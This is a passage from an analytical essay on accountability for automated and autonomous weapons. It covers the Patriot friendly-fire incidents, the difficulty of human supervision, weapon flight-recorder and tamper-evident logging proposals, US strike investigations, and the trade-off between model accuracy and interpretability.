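US Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command post ordered two launches. The summary did not explain why any person or computer had misidentified the jet as a missile.

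In Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The Patriot missile's seeker then looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and probably locked on to the F/A-18, which was nearby.

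According to the official summary, several people mistook a real aircraft for a missile and decided to shoot, whereas Hawley says the track was false and nobody meant to fire yet. Better classification would help if the official summary is right, but if Hawley is right, the crew needed a clear reminder of which mode they were in. Hawley also says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

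Hawley worked on the Army's own study of the shootdowns, so his account deserves weight. Scharre tells much the same story but relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so his account is not independent confirmation. The Defense Science Board wrote that for these incidents there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", and its full report is classified. A log of the mode, the launcher settings and the radar data would settle much of the disagreement, though it would not show what the officer meant by "ready".

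### Why supervising Patriot was harder than operating it

After the two shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly.

An operator who controls a weapon directly has a fairly good idea of what is going on, because they keep handling information and making decisions, whereas a supervisor mostly watches. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to notice it and work out what the system has been doing before they can act. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. They also point out that supervisors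 rarely use the skills they would need to take over, and so lose them.

Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write a log. Hawley and colleagues warn that operators can make the entries without thinking about their meaning. An investigator can therefore find an orderly log from a shift when the operators weren't paying attention.

Hawley argues that more automation requires more training, because a supervisor has to know how the system reaches its results to tell when they are wrong. With a poorly trained crew, a supervised system is in practice fully automatic. But after 1991 the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which did not prepare crews for unfamiliar situations. US rules required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience having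 somebody at the console was often enough to meet the requirement.

Hawley says that a 1992 draft had already warned of all this, and that a member of the Army's investigation later said the draft had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The published version dates from 2005 and discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot tell from it how specific the original warning was. Still, Patriot's accidents match the research on automation well, and controlled experiments have since tested parts of the argument.

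Hawley and colleagues also pass on a recommendation made in 2000 by three automation researchers, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The three argued that designers should consider keeping people actively involved even if a fully automated system would, in theory, perform better. Supervisors who only watch may be unable to help when the automation fails, so giving up some performance can help limit the consequences of that failure.

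### Were these "normal accidents"?

Better crews might not be enough to prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have many parts that can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly sets off another and leaves little time to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal", by which he meant that they are inevitable in the long run, even if rare.

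Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal caused two water pumps to shut off. A valve in the backup cooling system had been left closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it was closed. Another valve then stuck open, and its light failed. Operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was simple on its own, but together they were very hard to understand from the control room.

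Scharre applies the theory to Patriot. The Tornado was shot down because the computer's classification, the IFF and the human check all failed at once. Scharre thinks people could have coped with one or two of these failures. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But with about 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 sorties, there may have been millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. A very small chance of error on each occasion was enough to produce both incidents. The risk to any one flight was therefore low, even though a Patriot launch was alarmingly likely to be a mistake.

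Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 accident better than the Tornado one. According to Hawley, commanders introduced the standby rule to prevent another accident, but it combined with the automatic mode to help cause one, which is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. The Tornado accident also had many causes, but it looks more like the result of preventable neglect. Training exercises had already shown that the encrypted form of IFF performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The missing codes and communications equipment were straightforward problems too.

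Scharre's larger argument is about operational risk, which includes how much damage a weapon can do before somebody stops it. People approved or set off the launches in 2003, so human control did not prevent the first mistake in either case, but people could halt the system afterwards. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, as might other batteries with the same software. Scharre therefore wants a person in the loop as a fail-safe wherever possible. The risk of repeated mistakes is a good reason to care about being able to stop a weapon, even if its operators are little better than the computer at judging targets.

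### Speed and repair

Hawley accepts the objection that a slow Patriot is useless against ballistic missiles. Intercepting a missile involves steps too complex and quick for people to direct, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every shot. Crews can trust automation too little as well as too much. The Defense Science Board also thought that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but it objected to relying on one in 2003, when Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

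After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. This oversight did no harm because no more missiles came, but against an enemy with more missiles it could have led to many deaths.

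A rule that lets Patriot fire automatically at missiles but requires human approval for aircraft fails when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, and Patriot shot down the F/A-18 while engaging a supposed ballistic missile. Independent checks are more promising. The inquiries recommended working IFF, a test of it after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more sharing of radar data between batteries. Most of these would reduce the danger without requiring crews to think faster.

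After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added checks to the chain of command for firing. It also taught crews to question the computer's classifications and to practise on cases like those of 2003. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley was less satisfied a year later, because training was not much longer and crew members still moved on before they became really good at the job. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. Other systems have had similar trouble. In December 2024 a US cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby carrier, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other things.

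## Proposals for a flight recorder on weapons

The tapes on the Vincennes were running when its crew fired, but US commanders in 1991 left their Patriot recorders unplugged. Several researchers have since proposed that armed robots should always carry a recorder, like an airliner's flight recorder. Their purposes differ, which affects what it would store and who would keep the recordings.

### The main proposals

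In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor", software that checks a robot's decision to fire before the weapon can act on it. Programmers write the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints. Some forbid firing, for example into a cemetery, and others require it, for example at a target the commander has ordered the robot to attack. The governor lets the robot fire only if at least one constraint requires it and none forbids it. Two people would have to act together to override a refusal, and the system would record the override.

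Arkin also hoped that robots working beside soldiers would monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that their presence alone might make soldiers behave better. His evidence included the survey on soldiers' reluctance to report comrades.

A governor's log would be fairly informative because it would list the constraints that applied. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes recording a governor's internal states so that investigators can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. But a governor depends on the robot's sensors for information. If the recognition software labels a drilling truck a launcher, as in the invented attack, the log will show that the governor correctly applied the rules for a launcher.

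In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed policing a ban on autonomous weapons by checking records of attacks afterwards. Inspecting the weapons would not be enough, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, and an army could change the software as soon as inspectors leave. States could keep remotely operated weapons, but they would have to be able to show that a person had selected each target and ordered each attack.

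The control station would save the video and data that the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device, called a "glass box" because its design would be public, would store the time of the command and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code computed from the record, and it no longer matches if anyone alters a single bit. The station would also send the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, and that box would record the time of the shot.

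If the weapon's box holds the hash, the weapon was in contact with that station. A command that came before the shot could have caused it. Inspectors from a treaty organization would collect the hashes periodically. If they later had doubts about an attack, they could ask the state for the full record and check it against the hash.

The scheme could show that somebody gave a command, although Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove who. An operator who approves every suggestion leaves much the same record as a careful one, so the scheme could not show that the person had judged the target. Comparing the times also requires two clocks that agree closely, and many weapons set their clocks by satellite signals that an enemy can jam.

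Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should continuously record its sensor data and internal status, so that investigators could establish how and why it had caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The team had already tested recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

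The draft would need many changes before it suited a weapon. It suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. In the eleven seconds before the invented munition hit the truck, that would produce five or six readings and one or two pictures. Recording the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional. But the draft has data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. On a weapon, this would partly address the fear that US commanders had about Patriot's recorders.

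Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At the higher levels, investigators get a record of the system's decisions and the reasons for them, and users get explanations while the system is running. A weapon could therefore reach a high level for investigators but a low one for the operator who has eleven seconds to act. Buyers can use the standard to specify the levels they want, but it does not set the level a weapon should reach.

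Much of the design work in 2025 and 2026 has been on software agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks using other software. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for such agents, with entries anchored on a blockchain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) does cover autonomous weapons. It proposes entering each AI system in a legal register, tying it to an identified person or organization, and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it runs, but it lists empirical validation among its open questions. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann wrote that the glass boxes still needed development and testing, and that the ways states might cheat needed systematic study. Armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, as Altmann also notes, so the untested part is mainly the methods that would let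 outsiders trust those recordings.

### A log of one attack

A useful log of the invented attack would contain at least the following:

| Entry | Example | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The images the recognition software received, and wider video of the area | Whether the people near the truck were visible |
| Software and model | Version numbers and a hash of the model file | Whether this was the version the army had tested |
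| Settings | Search area, thirty minutes, threshold of 0.85, and who changed it | Whether the munition stayed within its limits |
| Candidate targets | Truck 0.91, tractor 0.62, shed 0.40 | What else it came close to attacking |
| Human commands | Release order, and no abort | What people did, and when |
| Communications | When the message left the munition and when it appeared on the screen | Whether the operator could have stopped the attack |
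| Time and position | Clock, location and the estimated error of each | Where the munition was at each step |

The communications entry is easy to overlook, but it can help explain why the operator pressed no key. If the message took nine of the eleven seconds to reach the screen, the operator had only two seconds to respond. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) also proposes that a recorder store the effects of what a system did, and recommends using the data to study near misses as well as accidents. If a munition destroys itself, another camera or somebody who visits the site has to record the effects.

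To replay the decision, engineers need the images exactly as they entered the model, after the software had cropped and resized them. The video isn't enough, because compression changes its pixels slightly, which might turn a score of 0.91 into 0.88. Engineers also need the model file, the code around it and preferably the same type of chip, because chips can round long calculations differently. The rounding difference could decide the outcome for a score of 0.8500, though it hardly matters for a score of 0.91.

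If the software tracks an object from frame to frame, the score also depends on earlier frames, so engineers must start the replay before the truck appears or load a saved copy of the software's internal state. If the software uses random numbers, they also need the seed, the starting value that determines the whole sequence. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, records the seed and a hash of the model. The idea goes back to older systems that logged a program's inputs and random choices.

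### What fits in storage

The text of such a log is small, and video takes up nearly all the space. For the munition's thirty-minute flight, the sizes would be roughly as follows:

| What the recorder keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Thirty text records a second, 500 bytes each | 27 MB |
| Compressed video at 4 megabits a second | 0.9 GB |
| Every image as it entered the model, at 640 by 640 pixels | 66 GB |
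| Uncompressed 1080p colour video at 30 frames a second | 336 GB |

Thirty minutes of compressed video at 4 megabits per second takes up 900 MB. Uncompressed 1080p video of the same length has 54,000 frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, each frame takes up about 6.2 MB and the whole video about 336 GB, more than 370 times the compressed size. Compression stores mostly the changes between frames and discards fine detail. A person seen from a kilometre up may be only a few pixels, so compression could remove detail needed to identify them.

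A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 336 GB, but the recorder would have to write 187 MB every second, which is too fast for many cheap cards. A sensible compromise would be to keep compressed video of the whole flight, and uncompressed video for the minute around each candidate target that scores above, say, 0.5. Each of those minutes takes about 11 GB. However, the weapon's own software selects the candidates. If it fails to detect a group of children, the recorder will keep only compressed video of them.

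Armed forces also have to decide which flight records to keep. Under the draft standard for the ethical black box, a full recorder overwrites its oldest records. This is fine if somebody collects the data soon after an accident. But an army that saves only the records of flights that ended in a strike cannot work out how often its weapons almost attacked the wrong target. The US Army lacked this kind of information about Patriot after 1991.

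### How to make a log tamper-evident

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code. To protect a whole sequence of records, the recorder feeds each code into the calculation of the next:

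h(i) = H(h(i-1), record(i))

Suppose record 400 shows that an officer lowered the attack threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, and somebody alters the record to hide this. Then h(400) changes, which changes h(401), and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who has the original final code will see that it no longer matches the log.

But if the battalion holds the only copy of the records and their codes, it can edit record 400 and recalculate all the later codes in moments, and the forged chain will be consistent. Digital signatures make this harder. The recorder signs its codes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But somebody who gets the secret key can sign a false log. Forward-secure logs, which the computer scientists Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described in 1997, limit the damage by regularly replacing the key and erasing the old one, so that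 somebody who seizes the recorder at noon cannot forge the morning's entries.

Sending the codes promptly to a separate body protects the log better. If the body receives them once a week, the battalion has up to a week to rewrite the log. The body also needs to know how many records to expect, because a chain with its end cut off is still valid.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares AI-agent logs with aviation records. People trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator controls how it is opened. A log written by the operator's own system is more like a logbook kept by the crew, even if it is tamper-evident. The paper proposes adding a hardware component that certifies which software wrote the log and having a separate party check the certificate.

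These methods can show that nobody altered a record after the recorder sealed it, but not that the record was true or complete. If an enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, the recorder will seal that false position. The log will also omit any order given over a private phone and any flight made while the recorder was switched off.

People can also write false entries to begin with, and a hash chain would preserve them. In November 2021 The New York Times reported that an Air Force lawyer had accused a US special operations unit of making false entries in its strike log, in a complaint about a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria. A later Pentagon review of that strike found no intent to conceal.

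### Objections from armed forces

An enemy who captures a munition might read its log and learn how it finds targets. Encryption largely prevents this. The recorder can encrypt its data with a public key while the matching secret key stays at headquarters, so even the munition cannot decrypt its earlier records. The captor would still have the munition's software and model, which are probably more valuable than the log.

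The conflict between military secrecy and inspection is harder to resolve. In the glass-box scheme, the treaty organization holds only hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the attack, and Altmann suggests it wait months, but not much more than a year, before requesting the full record. By then the information should no longer affect the fighting, but the same sensors and software may stay in service for decades. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) adds that AI could make armed forces even more secretive, because officials cannot easily tell which data might be useful to an enemy's system.

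A munition that explodes destroys its recorder. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before they strike, but concedes that this case needs more work. A 32-byte hash will get through on almost any link, but it is useless if the data it matches has been destroyed. One uncompressed image of the size in the table above is about 1.2 MB, which takes two and a half seconds to send at 4 megabits a second. In eleven seconds the munition could send four such images if it was not also using the link for video.

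A weapon with no communications link cannot send any data. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), weapons with little or no connection may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make it very difficult to check whether an attack was lawful. This problem now affects many drones in Ukraine.

Altmann considers the cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large drone, but less so for an expendable one that costs a few hundred dollars. Tamper-evident logging also uses computing power, and Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues were still redesigning it to run faster in 2025 (*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*). Paying people to go through the recordings may be the larger expense. Wells notes that much of the information the US military has collected in Afghanistan since 2001 remains untranslated.

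Few armies will want to produce evidence against themselves, which seems to be the hardest objection to answer. But records can also clear an army of blame, and this is part of Gubrud and Altmann's case to governments. In 2022 fighters from the Russian Wagner Group buried bodies near a base that French troops had just left in Mali, and social media accounts blamed the French. A French drone had filmed the burial, and France released the video.

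A state that can choose which recordings to release will release those that help it and withhold the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers building verification devices into military systems, acknowledges that a state could also halt verification at any moment. The paper suggests the arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. A treaty could help by treating a missing record as a violation, though states would then argue about which records the enemy had destroyed.

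Finally, a log may show what a weapon did without showing why. This is a minor problem for Arkin's governor, because its constraints are written as rules, but a more serious one for a neural network. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn that opaque models could keep investigators from learning how a weapon reached a decision, and suggest that states assess opacity when they review a weapon's legality. Engineers can still learn much from a replay, for instance by erasing the mast from the image and checking whether the score drops.

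### Battlefield records in court

A court may be unable to obtain even a detailed log. Wells explains that military records are almost always classified and that the law usually does not oblige an army to hand them over. If the data came from an ally, the ally normally has to agree as well. Soldiers under fire rarely document where and how they collected evidence, so there may be gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence at each point. Hash chains and signatures could help with this, at least once the recorder has sealed the data.

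A court may also need an expert or the person who collected the data to vouch for it. This gets complicated if one AI system steered the drone, another sharpened the picture and a third identified a face, because each system may need its own expert. That is a good reason to keep the original images along with any enhanced ones. Defendants have rights, including access to evidence that might help their defence, and armed forces may refuse to share anything if they fear having to disclose more.

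A Ukrainian case shows that these problems can be overcome. In June 2022 a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed Russian forces firing on a civilian couple's car near Izium. Soldiers then picked up the wounded husband and threw him into a ditch. The military gave the video to the police, who interviewed the victims, collected shell casings and found intercepted calls in which a Russian soldier described what had happened. Information from a prisoner of war helped identify the speaker as Klim Kerzhaev, a company commander. A court convicted Kerzhaev in absentia and sentenced him to fifteen years.

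The video was vital, but the calls and the prisoner were also needed to identify who committed the crime. The Ukrainian military had good reason to share the video because it showed the enemy. A military has less reason to share its own weapon's log, which mostly contains evidence about its own side.

A court would also want to know what that side's commanders understood about the weapon. Bo and colleagues suggest looking at the information that users received, such as manuals. West (2024) argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that existing rules on the responsibility of commanders and states are sufficient, as long as commanders have predictable systems, proper training and discipline.

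### What US strike records led to

Bo and colleagues quote a 2018 statement by the British government that accountability "might even be improved" by the recording systems an autonomous weapon would need, and a similar American statement from 2019. The United States has recorded its drone and air strikes for years, so its experience is a reasonable test of this claim, even though people chose the targets.

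On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organization. Drones had followed the car for about eight hours. The military announced that it had stopped an attack by Islamic State, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The New York Times established much of what had happened from interviews and security-camera footage, which showed Ahmadi loading containers of water. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September.

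Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He said the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that this was easy to miss in real time. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. Confirmation bias also affected the crew of the Vincennes. The review found no violation of law, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody. The full report was classified, and the public saw the drone video only in January 2022, after The New York Times sued for it.

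The recordings helped Said work out what had gone wrong. They did not stop the military from first giving a false account, which reporters disproved with evidence from the ground.

A larger sample comes from the journalist Azmat Khan's study of Pentagon files, published in The New York Times from December 2021. Khan obtained 1,311 military assessments of reports that air strikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. None of the released files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action.

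The low number of credible cases is partly due to how the military investigated. Its assessors relied heavily on strike logs and aerial video, which does not show people inside buildings. They visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Khan visited nearly 100 sites and found that misidentified targets were a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents there, compared with 4 per cent in the military's files. If a family was not visible on video before a strike, an investigation that relies mainly on footage from the same camera is likely to miss them too.

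The absence of discipline is harder to interpret. An honest mistake can kill civilians without breaking the law, and these files assessed whether the reports were credible, so any punishment might have been recorded elsewhere. Other cases have led to discipline. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel, though none faced criminal charges. The victims belonged to a well-known organization that had given US forces the hospital's coordinates and could publicly demand answers.

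The files also have uses besides punishment. According to Bo and colleagues, critics complain that militaries treat each investigation as a separate event and so miss recurring problems. They recommend routine administrative and safety investigations, which do not have to wait for a suspected war crime. In 2026 a US Senate committee approved text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository could reveal patterns like those Khan found, if the people who run it also collect evidence from the ground.

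## Does a more accurate model have to be harder to understand?

The assumption that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand is weak for some kinds of data but much stronger for the images that many newer weapons use. Engineers who replay the invented attack may still not know why the model gave the drilling truck a score of 0.91. A common view is that armed forces have to accept this, because a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers recognizes vehicles better than any set of rules a person could read. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a large programme based on roughly this view in 2017.

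### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between a model's performance and its explainability. They drew a graph with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, at the other. They called the graph "notional", so the positions were rough impressions rather than measurements.

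DARPA hoped to get explanations without losing much accuracy, and it funded several approaches until 2021. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features a person would recognize, or trained a second network to explain the first one's decisions in words. Others worked on interpretable models such as lists of rules. Researchers could also vary the inputs to any finished model, observe how its outputs changed, and infer a simpler model that behaved in roughly the same way. DARPA called this last approach model induction, and it produces post-hoc explanations.

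Eleven teams built systems for two kinds of user, neither of whom had to stop an attack within seconds. One was an intelligence analyst who decides which of the items a program finds in large amounts of video and other media are worth pursuing. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions, reads the explanations in a review afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate next time.

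*Explainable AI (XAI)*, by DARPA's Matt Turek, reports one result that goes against the graph. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method to correct a neural network's mistakes. The method finds the parts of a picture that the network relied on and compares them with the evidence it relied on in training. If they do not match, the method can change the answer. This raised accuracy on pictures of aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, removing about one mistake in nine, and gains on dogs and birds were similar or larger. So explanation tools do not have to reduce accuracy. But the network itself was as opaque as before, so the result is not evidence that a readable model could have done as well.

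### What the trade-off means in mathematical terms

Let R(f) be the share of vehicles that a model f gets wrong. Let F be the set of all models that engineers could build for a given sensor, and I the smaller set of models that a person could follow. Every model in I is also in F, so the best model in F is at least as accurate as the best model in I. The price of interpretability is the difference between them:

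Δ = R(best model in I) − R(best model in F) ≥ 0

A model that is easier to understand can be just as accurate as a more complex one. Suppose a district contains 100 vehicles, 20 of them rocket launchers, and a weapon's software can tell only whether a vehicle has a long body and whether it carries tubes.

| Body | Tubes | Launchers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 18 | 2 |
| Long | No | 2 | 28 |
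| Short | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Short | No | 0 | 40 |

Suppose also that a rule counts as interpretable only if it uses a single question. The best such rule is to attack anything with tubes. It makes 14 mistakes, missing 2 launchers and hitting 12 other vehicles. A rule that uses both questions and attacks only long vehicles with tubes makes 4 mistakes, so Δ is 10 percentage points. The difference comes entirely from the ten short vehicles with tubes, perhaps pick-ups carrying drainpipes. If those ten vehicles had no tubes, both rules would make 4 mistakes and Δ would be zero.

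People can follow far more than two questions, so a realistic limit would be looser. But all ten of the simpler model's extra mistakes in this example are attacks on vehicles that are not launchers. An army that gives up accuracy so that its officers can understand a weapon may be putting civilians at greater risk.

Engineers rarely find the best model in either set, because they have a limited number of labelled pictures to learn from. Write E(I) and E(F) for the extra errors this causes. The models that engineers end up with then differ by

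R(learned model in I) − R(learned model in F) = Δ + E(I) − E(F)

A larger set of models offers more ways to fit chance patterns in the data, so E(F) is often larger than E(I). If E(F) exceeds E(I) by more than Δ, the simpler model is more accurate.

For instance, engineers might add eight irrelevant yes-or-no measurements to the example, such as whether the vehicle is dusty, each equally likely to be yes or no. A lookup table could then hold a separate answer for each of the 1,024 combinations, and it could be filled in to match the two-question rule exactly. But if the engineers fill it in from 200 pictures, about four in five new vehicles will have a combination that none of the pictures covered. If the weapon leaves those vehicles alone, the table gets about 18 per cent of all vehicles wrong, mostly by missing launchers, while the one-question rule gets 14 per cent wrong. With a few hundred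 thousand pictures, the table's error rate would fall to close to 4 per cent.

Neural networks generalize much better than lookup tables, so the example exaggerates the problem. Still, an army may have very few pictures of a new enemy launcher.

### Measurements and images

In a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that a more accurate model doesn't have to be harder to understand. She objected that DARPA's graph had no dataset behind it and no defined scale on either axis. She added that people who do compare models often test a decision-tree method from 1984 against the latest neural network, when they should use the best modern interpretable methods.

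Rudin also expected Δ to be small often, because on many problems a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and a large enough collection of good models will probably include a simple one. A readable model also helps people find and fix errors in their data, which can make the next model more accurate.

There is good evidence that a model can be easy to understand without losing accuracy when the data is tabular, meaning that each column represents something specific, such as age or speed. Some US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues found that three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS.

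In a 2015 hospital study, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up the effects of each measurement and of some pairs of measurements, so doctors can see every effect on a chart. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the one who died a higher risk about 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for a random forest, an opaque model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The charts also showed that the data made asthma look protective. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. Doctors could see this error and remove it from the model, whereas a random forest could have learned it without anyone noticing.

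Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. Before a model can apply a rule about tubes, it has to find the tubes, whatever the angle, light or camouflage. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which tested software on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, a neural network missed the right label in its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the photographs. The runner-up, which relied on image features designed by people, did so for 26.2 per cent. Neural networks have dominated image recognition since.

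Rudin thinks that interpretable models can compete here too. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of the picture, such as a wing, with similar parts of training pictures. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they had started from, and several such networks combined were about as accurate as some of the best networks. But in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the network's measure of similarity could differ from a person's. Image compression that people barely notice could change the match. Readers could therefore easily misunderstand the network's explanation, even though it was easy to read.

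Weapons also differ in the kind of data they use. A radar track consists of speed, altitude and heading, and readable rules can classify it, as Patriot's did, though not always correctly. A munition that finds trucks with a camera depends on images, so requiring a readable model would probably make it less accurate. How much less is hard to say, because results on bird photographs are weak evidence about trucks under camouflage nets at dusk.

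### Why armed forces end up with opaque models

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that military needs push armed forces towards the tasks on which readable models perform worst. Armed forces automate both to act faster than the enemy and to keep weapons working when jamming cuts their communications. Jamming is likely in places the enemy controls, which may be large cities that the weapon's own side hasn't mapped in detail. The weapon's sensors detect only part of what is there. Allies, civilians and enemies react to one another, and the scene changes while the computer is calculating.

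Programmers cannot write a rule for every situation like this, so they train a model on examples. Kwik and Van Engers compare this to learning to ride a bicycle, which people do by trying rather than by following an explanation. They also point out that automation has progressed faster in the air and at sea, where there are few obstacles, than on land. The Israeli army used its Guardium ground vehicle autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which is well mapped and changes little.

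The argument supports learned models more strongly than it supports opaque ones. Caruana's pneumonia model also learned from examples, and doctors could read it. The claim that learned models have to be opaque is most convincing for perception, where the alternatives to neural networks are poor. It is less convincing for the software that selects the weapon's response to an object it has recognized.

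Kwik and Van Engers are right, though, that opacity can come from the system as a whole. Several models that a person could understand separately may combine into a system that nobody can understand. Designers may also add randomness so that the enemy cannot exploit patterns in a weapon's behaviour, or let the weapon keep learning in the field. Both make its behaviour harder to predict.

Kwik and Van Engers think opacity makes international humanitarian law harder to apply at every stage, including the legal review of a weapon, the commander's forecast before an attack, and the investigation of a mistake, when a court may have to decide what the user intended or could have foreseen.

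At that last stage, opacity can protect the people responsible, because they can say they did not know what the weapon would do. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate this with the American case of Michael Coscia, whose trading software placed fake orders to move prices. A court found that Coscia had acted intentionally, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that did this. If the software had been told only to maximize profit and had learned to place fake orders by itself, proving intent would have been much harder.

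Kwik and Van Engers conclude that IHL does not expressly ban opaque AI, but that "an argument could be made" that no state can use a fully opaque weapon and still meet all its obligations. By fully opaque they mean a system that cannot be interpreted at all. Few systems are that opaque, since engineers can nearly always change an input and see how the output changes. Kwik and Van Engers also accept that a commander in the field needs only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave, and think knowing how its inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough.

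Kwik and Van Engers advise building interpretability in during development and, if necessary, stopping the model from learning after that and removing any randomness. States would have to spend more time and money and accept weaker performance. Kwik and Van Engers leave open how much weaker, and acknowledge the objection that a more accurate weapon might save more lives.

### How post-hoc explanations work and how they mislead

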